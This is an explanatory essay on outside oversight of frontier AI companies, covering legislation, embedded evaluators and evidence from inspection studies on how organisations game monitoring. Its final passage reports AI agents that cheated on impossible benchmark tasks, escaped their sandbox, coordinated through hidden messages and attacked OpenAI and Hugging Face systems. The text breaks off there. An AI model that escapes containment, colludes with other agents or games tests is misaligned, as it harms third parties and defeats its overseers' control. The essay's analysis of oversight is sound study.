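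The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, as Restrepo (2026) notes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed it. The bill would also override state laws that impose duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, so some of its appeal to companies may have little to do with verification. LegiScan's *US HB9925* records no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees on 23 July 2026. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. On 29 September, opponents in the Senate blocked a separate bill for mandatory reviews.

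Amodei now wants more than the FRONTIER Act offers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes his November proposal. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The proposal answers much of Hill's objection to Amodei's September plan, but it is an outline and does not define "unacceptable".

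| Route | Who may look | How often | What can follow a bad finding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission and experts it appoints | When the Commission sees cause | Required changes, restriction or withdrawal of a model, fines | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | No compulsory outside auditor; the state receives reports | Regular risk summaries, plus incident reports | Fines | In force |
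| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Independent auditor | Every year | Daily fines, court orders | Referred to House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Licensed verifier | Continuing, with reports at least every six months | Recommended fixes, reported to the government; emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk | Referred to House committees |
| Amodei's outline | Embedded evaluators, agencies and licensed testers | Continuing, and at each new frontier model | Government can block training, internal use or release | Proposal |

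American politics may become more favourable in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has already presented a framework for catastrophic AI risks. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be ready to cooperate.

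### The case for starting without a law

Supporters of voluntary oversight can argue that it starts sooner. METR's team was at work inside Anthropic by 15 October, about a month after Amodei promised to let evaluators in. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department up to 180 days to write its licensing rules. Very large developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable verifier was licensed to hire one. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, some companies might have no verifier until the second half of 2028, which is a long delay in this industry.

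Voluntary arrangements are also easier to change. If evaluators find they need training logs more than interviews, they and the company can agree on that within a week, while a regulator might need a new rule. This is a good argument against writing detailed tests into law, but a weaker one against supervision, since Wills wants to give officials discretion for the same reason.

It is also unclear what a law would require people to do. When it announced its partnership with Accenture, Anthropic said that embedded evaluation had no standards yet for access or reporting and no settled source of funding. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal for regulation is much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risk or who should assess it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a would-be verifier must show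 the government its methods before it gets a licence. Evaluators now working inside companies are well placed to develop those methods. Leicht agrees that there are few evaluators. He thinks METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job, and doesn't want the government to depend on one organisation.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would therefore introduce oversight in stages. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wants an industry-funded body under federal oversight to begin with voluntary pre-release reviews, which could later become a condition of selling a model. Amodei wants an agency that can block releases from its first day. Both accept compulsion eventually. Under Hassabis's plan, however, legislators might lose interest if the voluntary stage goes smoothly, or the companies that most need review might never join.

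Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one defecting company could put the public at risk. Anthropic has adopted some restraints without a new law requiring them. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models, and it has postponed its next training run from November to January to work on security and alignment. But it could drop the 14-day wait as quickly as it adopted it.

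## The argument that oversight misleads or backfires

Sceptics doubt that weak oversight is better than none, which is an assumption behind both arguments so far. They think outside evaluators can lead people to trust a company too much, or lead the company to behave worse, and that legal powers would worsen some of these problems.

### Credibility the company hasn't earned

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has social and financial ties to the company's circle and Anthropic could remove its evaluators at will. METR also has about 35 employees, compared with Anthropic's thousands, and Gyges thinks only a tiny fraction of METR's staff evaluate models. Gyges thinks Amodei's comparison of METR with bank supervisors does harm by inviting the public to trust METR as it would trust a government examiner. Gyges calls the arrangement a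 "fig leaf" and suspects that it is meant to obstruct real oversight.

An evaluator's approval can give a company credibility it hasn't earned if readers overestimate how strict the evaluator is. Suppose half of all companies are careful, and an evaluator approves all of those but also 80% of the careless ones, because it is friendly to companies or understaffed. An approval should raise a reader's confidence that a company is careful from 50% to only 56%. But a reader who believes the evaluator approves just 10% of careless companies will be 91% confident.

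Buyers who believe the higher figure may stop asking questions, and legislators may see less need for a law. A careless company could then have less to fear than it did before the evaluation, when everyone knew that nobody had checked.

People have mistaken METR's work for auditing before. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR had never claimed to audit anyone, and that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots. OpenAI's recent pilots could cause similar confusion. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and that it didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge of employee-like access. He thinks OpenAI's statement is plausibly true, but a reader who remembers Altman's pledge and sees the word "embedded" could easily conclude that OpenAI has kept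 it.

The best reply is that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that if they did, other scientists could judge their work, and companies would gain less by choosing friendly evaluators. Cotra works at METR but shares some of the sceptics' unease. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She would rather evaluators investigate open questions, as scientists do.

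METR's recent work suggests that an evaluator chosen by a company can still criticize it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but added that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

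Cotra's remedy has so far worked only in part. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying its publication could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement about the redacted evidence.

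### Work done for the auditor

Even a strict evaluator with plenty of staff could do harm if the company starts working to satisfy the evaluator. *The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, makes this argument about the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can't watch everything a doctor or teacher does, so they mostly check the organisation's own systems of control. The organisation then has to build systems that produce records for them to check.

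Power describes two ways auditing can go wrong. In *decoupling*, the organisation sets up a unit to satisfy the auditors, and everyone else carries on as before. In *colonisation*, the audit changes the work. British universities, for example, faced official assessments that rewarded publications, which gave academics less reason to organise conferences or help colleagues with their papers. Power calls auditing a ritual because it can reassure people whether or not the work has improved.

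At an AI company, decoupling might mean that a compliance team writes excellent accounts of how the company monitors its AI agents, while the engineers who launch the agents ignore those accounts. Colonisation might mean that engineers choose whichever safety measures are easiest to document.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of another kind of software, used to interpret DNA evidence, and finds that an audit can plausibly meet the relevant standard without achieving what the standard's creators wanted. The paper also cites research finding that an audit can comply with New York City's law on automated hiring tools without fully assessing bias.

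Frontier AI may be heading the same way. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily, and often unintentionally, examine what is simplest to assess instead of what is most dangerous. They found that outside assessments at the end of 2025 focused on models' capabilities and tendencies, with little attention to safety culture or how companies managed risk. But evaluators had little access to anything except the models at the time, so this may change as they gain access inside companies.

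### What happens to unmeasured work

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that measurement can distort work even when the measurements are accurate. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends more time on the tested skills and less on things nobody can score, such as encouraging curiosity.

In their model, an employer chooses how strongly to reward a measured task. The worker also does a second task, which is valuable but impossible to measure, partly out of interest or professional pride. The best strength of reward, $\alpha$, is

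$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - \dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and $C_{12}$ describes how much extra work on one adds to the burden of the other. The worker therefore drops $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units of effort on the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. The denominator makes the reward weaker if the measurements are noisy ($\sigma^2$) and the worker dislikes risk ($r$).

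The numerator matters most for AI oversight. It is negative if the lost effort is worth more than the added effort. The employer then does better with no reward than with any positive one, even if the measurements are perfect.

Suppose oversight leads an AI company to spend four more weeks of staff time on tests that evaluators will check. Each of those weeks adds 2 units of safety, while a week spent looking for faults that nobody has thought of yet adds 5. If all four weeks come out of that search, the company gains 8 units and loses 20. If the company hires more people, so that only one week comes out of the search, it gains 8 and loses 5. Whether oversight helps depends on how much other safety work it displaces, which evaluators don't usually measure.

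AI training has a version of the same problem. *nostalgebraist's shortform* argues that Anthropic appeared to test successive versions of Claude 4 and adjust the training until the model passed most of the tests. It says this process guarantees a model that passes the tests, but not that the model is safe.

Holmström and Milgrom's result counts against strong rewards for narrow measures more than against oversight in general. If doing one kind of work makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the result reverses. Better logs, for example, might help evaluators check the monitoring and help engineers find new faults. Evaluators can also look at more of the work. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators receive any further information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, and that evaluators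 keep testing whether earlier fixes still work.

As another remedy, Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to some workers and the rest to others. An AI company could separate the staff who prepare evidence for evaluators from the researchers who look for unknown faults. That would protect the researchers' time, though it comes uncomfortably close to the decoupling Power describes.

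Giving overseers legal power doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. A fine for an incomplete checklist gives companies a strong incentive to complete the checklist, so a badly designed law could divert more effort from useful work than a voluntary review does. Supervisors with discretion, which Wills prefers, avoid some of this because they can ask about work that isn't on any list.

### Reasons not to look

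Oversight could also lead a company to learn less about its own models. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that developers may already have reasons to stay unaware of serious problems, and a duty to share findings can add another.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a serious fault. Testing for the fault costs 1 unit, and repairing it costs 10. Leaving it undetected would cost an expected 30 through accidents. Testing costs 3 on average and skipping it costs 6, so the company tests. Now suppose the company must share whatever it finds, and sharing this fault would cost another 20 in bad publicity and delay. The average cost of testing rises to 7, so the company is better off not testing. In this example, the duty to share backfires by discouraging testing if sharing the fault would cost more than 15.

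Staff may also become more careful about what they write down. If evaluators can read a company's Slack channels, as Leicht proposes, an engineer with doubts about a launch may raise them by phone or not at all. Both the evaluators and the company's own managers would then lose a useful record.

Charnock and colleagues accept that developers may fear what embedded evaluators will uncover, including improprieties that could lead to lawsuits. They suggest agreeing in advance how evaluators will publish findings, what the company may redact, and what happens if a court demands the evidence. In the example, halving the cost of sharing to 10 would reduce the average cost of testing to 5, and the company would test again.

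Making disclosure less painful conflicts with the remedy for false assurance, because the easiest way to do it is to disclose less. Charnock and colleagues try to manage this conflict by giving the developer only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. Evaluators would keep control of the text and say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. They would also publish detailed reports at least once a quarter, including recommendations the developer had yet to address.

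Another solution is to let outsiders look for problems. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic agreed to this, so companies don't always prefer ignorance. But a company that invites someone to attack its monitoring is probably not the most worrying one, and only a legal duty would bind a company that refused.

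Governments can also reward ignorance by demanding strong proof of danger before they regulate. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point to the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when calls for "evidence-based policy" helped delay regulation. They argue that AI regulation should therefore aim first to help people find and study the risks. On this view, the danger of wilful ignorance is a reason for more outside investigation, as long as the investigators don't have to rely on tests the company chose to run.

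### Costs that favour large companies

Some critics think the leading companies want oversight because it will hurt their competitors. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term "regulatory capture" for the legislation that Amodei outlined in November in the second of his two essays. The charge has a long history in economics. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, partly because it can keep new firms out.

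An audit at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four levels might cost $1 million. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $5 billion a year, but 20% for one earning $5 million. Charnock and colleagues add that assessments take up staff time and can slow or displace other work, which would be harder for a small team to absorb. They suggest standard contracts and a dedicated company liaison to reduce the burden.

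Large companies may also shape the terms of oversight. Evaluators are now developing their methods inside Anthropic and OpenAI. If those methods later become licence conditions, every new competitor will have to satisfy a system built around how those two companies work.

The usual answer to the concern that oversight costs shut out smaller firms is to exempt them, and existing laws and bills mostly do. Illinois' SB 315 requires a yearly independent audit only from large frontier developers. The lower tier of the FRONTIER Act starts at $1 billion of AI spending over three years, or about $333 million a year. A $1 million audit would add roughly 0.3% to that yearly spending, which is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market.

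A power to delay releases could matter more, because a leading company can probably survive a three-month delay, while a challenger that has just crossed the threshold might run out of money. Sacks's charge therefore applies more plausibly to the blocking powers in Amodei's plan than to the embedded evaluators. Even if the charge is correct, the plan could still work, since a rule can benefit Anthropic and also make AI safer.

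Companies might also support oversight because it requires little of them. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that AI evaluations have succeeded politically partly because they seem scientifically neutral and place a light burden on industry while the requirements stay low. Light requirements wouldn't exclude many competitors, but they could help prevent stricter rules. This is close to Gyges's suspicion and nearly the opposite of Sacks's, although both critics think the companies are acting in their own interest.

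### Where the three positions disagree

Much of the disagreement concerns facts that researchers can investigate, at least in older industries.

| Question | Those who trust in watching expect | Those who want legal power expect | Sceptics expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do organisations take more care when outsiders watch, and does it last? | Yes, because they may have to explain themselves | Mainly where care is cheap | Better records, and more work on whatever the outsiders measure |
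| Can outsiders see what matters? | Yes, with employee-like access | Only if the company can't refuse them | They will see what is easiest to document |
| Do they report it? | Yes, if they are free to publish | Reliably only if they also answer to an authority | Friendly evaluators will soften their findings |
| Do companies fix what outsiders report? | Recruits, customers and the press will push them to | Not if the fix is expensive and nobody can order it | Some will avoid producing findings in the first place |
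| Do improvements spread to other companies? | Yes, through a race to the top | Only if the law binds everyone | Rivals will copy the label, or struggle with the cost |

The sceptics' argument also depends on a favourable review reassuring buyers and legislators more than it should. If it doesn't, weak oversight may waste money but is less likely to be dangerous.

Evidence that companies improve only under threat of penalties would favour oversight backed by legal power over voluntary monitoring. It wouldn't answer the sceptics, because penalties might have improved only the paperwork. To find out, researchers have to measure harm, such as injuries or pollution, as well as compliance.

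## Do organisations behave better when watched, and does it last?

Nobody has run an experiment that gave outside evaluators to some AI companies and withheld them from others. There are only a few AI companies, and the embedded evaluators arrived this autumn. However, governments and accreditation bodies inspect thousands of factories and hospitals, and they sometimes schedule inspections by lottery or on a fixed calendar.

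Inspectors usually go where there has been trouble, which makes their effect hard to measure. A factory that has just had a terrible year for accidents will probably have a better one next year whether or not anyone visits, so a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute that improvement to the inspection. Cases where a lottery decides who is inspected are valuable because they avoid this problem.

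### Two experiments with inspectors

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency picked some businesses in dangerous industries at random to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar, eligible businesses that the agency didn't pick. The inspected businesses had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. Both estimates are imprecise, with ranges of roughly 2–18% for injuries and 8–51% for costs, but neither range includes zero. The inspected businesses did not lose noticeably more sales or jobs, and they were no more likely to close.

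The team counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers keep for the safety agency. Levine (2012) explained why in testimony to Congress under the same title. Inspectors often find that the logs are incomplete and order the employer to improve them, so a business can seem to become more dangerous after an inspection. In the late 1980s, after the federal agency fined a few large plants for poor record-keeping, very large manufacturing plants more than doubled the injury rates they reported. Counts of safety incidents at AI companies will have the same problem, since a company with on-site evaluators may report more incidents only because it has started recording them.

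According to Levine, the drop in injuries after a single visit lasted at least five years, which was as long as the team followed the businesses.

A much larger federal trial suggests the California figure is a little optimistic. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 unusually dangerous workplaces that entered an inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over that year and the next three, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The lottery only partly determined which workplaces were inspected. About a fifth of those selected never received their inspection, and about a quarter of those not selected were inspected anyway within the following three years.

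The same researchers studied the programme again in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) and estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, or 9%. The missed and stray inspections probably explain part of the difference between the two figures. But the 3% comes from the analysis the team had committed to in advance, so it is the safer guide to whether inspections work at all. The two estimates suggest that a safety inspection prevents between a few per cent and a tenth of injuries.

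For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories. They required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The factories complied with emission limits only slightly more often than before.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspectors went to the wrong factories. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half of the factories less than once a year and visited those it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. The random visits turned up fewer extreme violators. Using a model fitted to the experiment, they estimated that the visits the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. This estimate depends on the model being right, but Johnson and colleagues reach a compatible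 conclusion about American workplaces, where they think better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many injuries.

Targeting explains a good deal of the difference in results between California and India. California's agency chose sites at random from dangerous industries, and the researchers mostly compared sites that were visited with sites that weren't. In India, regulators were already watching the worst offenders closely, so the extra visits had less left to improve.

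A second possible reason, which neither team tested, is that workplace accidents cost the employer money. By Levine's figures, an inspection saved the average business in the California sample about $6,600 a year in compensation costs, and avoiding lost production and the training of replacement workers would save more. An owner who learns that a machine is dangerous therefore has a selfish reason to fix it, whereas fixing a dirty factory's chimney mostly benefits the neighbours. This means a safety inspector can do some good just by informing the owner, while a pollution inspector has to change the owner's incentives.

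AI companies have both kinds of problem. A security hole that could leak customers' data is like the dangerous machine, and a company will usually want to hear about it. Patchy monitoring of the company's own AI agents is more like the chimney, because much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on people outside the company. The California result is encouraging for problems of the first kind but offers little evidence about the second.

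The Indian result also bears on how evaluators should spend their time. There are few enough frontier companies to visit them all, but each has many internal projects, and an evaluator who sampled these at random would mostly see harmless ones. It would be better to let evaluators follow their suspicions, as bank supervisors do, but they would need good leads. Duflo and colleagues found that even the Indian regulator, despite its skill in targeting, had poor information about which factories were polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

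### Care that lasts as long as the visit

Inspectors from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, arrive unannounced and stay for several days. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare admissions during the week of an inspection with those in the three weeks before and after, using data on 1.7 million admissions to 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks.

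After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. It was roughly three times as large in major teaching hospitals. The margin of error only just excludes zero, but when the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, the real dates produced a larger drop than 99.5% of the shuffled ones. The effect is therefore probably real, but death rates went back up once the inspectors had gone.

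Oddly, Barnett and colleagues found no improvement in hospital infections or in several standard measures of patient safety. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, published by Harvard Medical School, that the effect did not seem connected to what inspectors focus on. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses were just paying more attention to everything.

This is mildly surprising after Holmström and Milgrom, because the unmeasured work seems to have improved. But a hospital may be able to put extra effort into everything for one week and not for fifty. The study can't show what would happen if the inspectors stayed permanently.

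Whether an inspection is announced may affect its results less than one would expect. AHRQ PSNet's *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* describes a Danish trial that randomly assigned hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections. The two groups met the official performance indicators equally well. Perhaps hospitals can't improve much on these indicators between the warning and the inspection, or perhaps they keep up that part of their work anyway. The result concerns indicators rather than deaths, so it doesn't rule out that staff are more vigilant while inspectors are around.

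Studies of hand washing show how quickly this vigilance can come and go. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014), Srigley and colleagues used electronic sensors in two hospital units for eight months to record every use of soap or hand rub, and tracked the hospital's hand-hygiene auditors. (The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that someone is watching.) Staff used each dispenser within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times an hour for each dispenser out of the auditor's sight at the same moment.

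*Out of sight, out of mind*, by Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, recorded more than 365,000 hand washes on two transplant wards in Toronto. Staff in the room nearest an auditor washed their hands about two and a half times as often as usual. The increase began after the auditor arrived, did not extend into patients' rooms, and disappeared within an hour of the auditor leaving.

Hand washing doesn't show that an AI company's good behaviour would disappear within an hour of observers leaving. It is a small act that a busy person repeats all day and nobody records, whereas a decision to release a model involves many people and leaves documents behind. Some safety work is more like hand washing, though. An engineer who gets an alert about an AI agent can read the whole transcript or glance at it and close the alert. If evaluators are sitting nearby, engineers may read more of the alerts properly,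 but there is no particular reason to expect that to continue after the evaluators leave.

Levine's testimony mentions several possible reasons why one visit to a Californian workplace had an effect for five years, including that the employer fixed whatever caused a violation. A guard bolted onto a machine keeps protecting people when nobody is thinking about it, whereas the hospital staff seem only to have concentrated harder. If this explanation is right, an AI company that responds to evaluators by extending its monitoring to every agent will keep most of the benefit after the evaluators leave, but a company that just reads its alerts more carefully will not.

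### What happens between visits

The most informative study for choosing between continuous and periodic oversight is about air pollution monitoring in the United States. Under the Clean Air Act, counties with overly polluted air face penalties, including stricter rules for their factories and the possible loss of federal highway money. Measuring the fine particles in smoke and exhaust was expensive, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many monitoring stations take readings only every sixth day, on a schedule it published a year ahead.

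*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used a NASA satellite to estimate pollution on the five unmonitored days of the EPA's six-day cycle. The satellite passed over in the morning and measured haze in the whole column of air. This was cruder than using a filter on the ground, but it didn't follow the EPA's calendar. The study covered 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Very little else runs on a six-day cycle, so any regular difference between monitored and unmonitored days is hard to explain except as a response to the calendar.

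| How often the site measured pollution | Extra pollution on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Every sixth day, on average | 1.6% |
| Every sixth day, after a month above the annual limit | More than 7% |
| Every third day | Less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero |
| Every day | No sixth-day pattern |
| Every sixth day, for pollutants with no legal limit | None detected |
| Every sixth day, after the site had closed | None detected |

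On average the gap was small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. But local officials gamed the schedule when the result mattered to them. The gap was largest when a county was in danger of breaking the limit, and it disappeared when the air had recently been clean.

Zou found evidence that some cities time their air-quality warnings to the monitoring schedule. Cities can issue these warnings when they expect bad air, asking residents to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 of them and found that a city was about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The warnings do reduce traffic, so they are an easy way to improve a reading. This also suggests that an organisation can game a schedule without many people conspiring. A few officials who know the monitoring dates can do it, and the residents who drive less don't know they are helping. At an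 AI company, a manager who knew when evaluators were coming could delay a risky internal launch until the following week, and the engineers might not suspect the reason.

Industries differed in how easily they could respond. Counties with a lot of wood-product manufacturing were especially likely to have large gaps. Wood-product plants usually run at about 60% of capacity, so they can shift work from one day to another. Power plants pollute more, but they often run around the clock and would be expensive to turn down for a day. Similarly, an AI company can postpone a launch or tell staff to be careful for a week, but it can't build a new monitoring system or replace its training data overnight. Periodic reviews may be enough for things that change slowly, as Brundage and colleagues proposed on other grounds, and continuous observation could be kept for the rest.

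More than 800 stations measured other hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day calendar, but no legal standard applied to their readings, and Zou found no gap between monitored and unmonitored days around them. This supports the view that oversight needs legal power behind it, at least where the organisation has to give something up. Hospital staff washed their hands more when auditors were watching, without much threat of punishment, but handwashing takes a few seconds and it is embarrassing to be seen not doing it.

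Zou also found that when 490 of the sites that measured every sixth day closed, pollution rose on the days they would have measured and hardly changed on the others. Monitoring had apparently made the air cleaner on only one day in six. If a city cleans up only on that day, its official readings will show air 1.6% cleaner than on other days, while the true average improves by only about 0.3%. Anyone judging the policy by those readings would overestimate its effect roughly sixfold.

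### Whether continuous watching would do better

Measuring every third day instead of every sixth removed most of the gap. Daily measurement removed all of it, for about twice the cost of the sixth-day schedule. An embedded evaluator who stays for months closes the same kind of loophole, and since money is a minor obstacle in AI, there is a good case for paying for one.

However, the absence of a gap doesn't by itself show that daily monitoring makes the air cleaner. A city with a daily monitor might keep its air clean all week, or it might find that it can't afford to suppress pollution every day and stop trying. Either way, the satellite would show no difference between days. Zou thinks more frequent monitoring does improve air quality, but the results are more convincing evidence that it stops people from timing their pollution around the monitoring schedule.

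Closing that loophole raises the chance of detection, but it also makes the company pay for the precaution every day instead of one day in six. If exposure would do it little harm, the company might well skip the precaution even while evaluators are watching.

Continuous monitoring can also have gaps if the monitored organisation runs the equipment. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American air monitors for signs that local governments had shut them down strategically. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas, though most places showed no such pattern. AI companies run their own logging systems, so an evaluator who reads every log may still need to check whether any are missing.

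It may also matter whether a person is present. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes an intensive care unit in São Paulo that installed electronic counters in two rooms. When human observers were present, staff cleaned their hands on 65% of the occasions that required it according to the observers, and 71% according to the machine. When the machine was recording around the clock with no observer there, the figure was 40%. Two rooms are a small sample, but the machine did not seem to affect staff behaviour as a human observer did. AI companies that offer evaluators complete logs instead of desks in the office may therefore be providing good evidence while giving their own staff little reason to behave differently.

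Hand-washing research offers a little evidence against the worry that people will get used to observers. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reports that in studies before 2009, staff were 7 to 16 percentage points more likely to wash when watched openly than when watched in secret. In later studies, done after a new standard for when to wash was introduced, the difference was 30 to 34 points. The studies covered different hospitals, so the comparison is loose, but there is no sign of staff becoming indifferent.

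If anything, hospital staff improved their behaviour sooner when they recognised the observers. Workers interviewed for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* described a nurse who would warn the doctors to wash their hands when she saw the auditors come in. One hospital used students as auditors because nobody knew them, but the staff worked out who they were after about a month. AI evaluators with employee-like access will be known to everyone from their first day.

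But all of these auditors visited and then left. None of the studies followed people who worked beside the same observer for months, as they would in embedded evaluation, and it seems unlikely that anyone could stay on their best behaviour for that long. If the staff of an AI company relax after a few weeks, the evaluators' presence will have less effect on how carefully people work, but their findings will be more accurate because they will see how the company normally operates. That trade is worthwhile only if somebody acts on the findings. It would also make the first few weeks of an assessment the least representative, which is a problem for a six-week pilot like Transluce's.

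Observers can also change their behaviour. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines Chinese cities that gave contracts to the firms running their pollution monitors, and finds that measured pollution fell noticeably around the time of signing. Long stays give observers and companies more opportunity for this sort of arrangement, but a company could have evaluators all year round while the individuals or their employers rotate.

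### Few companies and rare disasters

Each of these studies relied on hundreds or thousands of similar organisations and on harms that happen often enough to count. Frontier AI has neither. Suppose each company has two serious incidents a year, and evaluators prevent 9.4% of them, as inspectors did in California. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 850 years of company records with evaluators and 850 without. If evaluators prevented half of all incidents, about 24 years of each would be enough. Collecting those records from six companies would still take eight years, and the results would cover only ordinary incidents, not a disaster that might happen once.

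Comparing companies that admit evaluators with companies that don't would be quicker but misleading. Levine gave Congress the example of the federal safety agency's voluntary programme, whose members have far fewer injuries than the average for their industries. But a low injury rate is a condition of joining. Suppose 100 average businesses adopt the programme's methods and the methods are useless. Some will still have fewer accidents by luck, and only those will qualify. The programme will then seem to have made average businesses safe. An AI company that volunteers for close scrutiny may likewise have been more careful to begin with, or may just have had a good year.

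The businesses in the California study also averaged about 34 employees. A modest saving or a small fine could be worth a manager's attention at a business that size, while a frontier AI company may barely notice either. However, a rich company can more easily hire extra people to deal with evaluators.

The five-year effect in California is probably the finding that applies least to AI companies. A guard fitted to a factory machine lasts as long as the machine, but AI companies replace their models within months and constantly rewrite their software. A safety gap that evaluators find in March may be closed soon afterwards and open again by autumn, in a system that didn't exist when they looked. Repeated or continuous oversight therefore makes more sense for AI than for most factories, even if nobody is trying to cheat.

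Researchers could still learn something by comparing teams or days within a company. If forty teams use AI agents, researchers could randomly choose twenty for close review, and evaluators could later check how well all forty were monitoring their agents. Teams talk to each other, so the unreviewed ones might also improve, which would hide part of the effect. Evaluators could also copy Zou and compare how thoroughly engineers handled alerts on days when evaluators were in the office and on days when they weren't, though this would require records from the days they were away.

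## Can outside experts see what matters?

Evaluators can deter only the lapses they have some chance of finding. That chance is $p$ in the incentive condition, and working in the company's office doesn't guarantee that it is high. Evaluators also have to look at the right stage of a model's development and recognise a problem when they see one.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example of what they can miss if they look only at finished models.

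### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tested the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it used only internally. It had tens of thousands of AI agents attempt ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. The agents ran in a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. Some escaped and attacked OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

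Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

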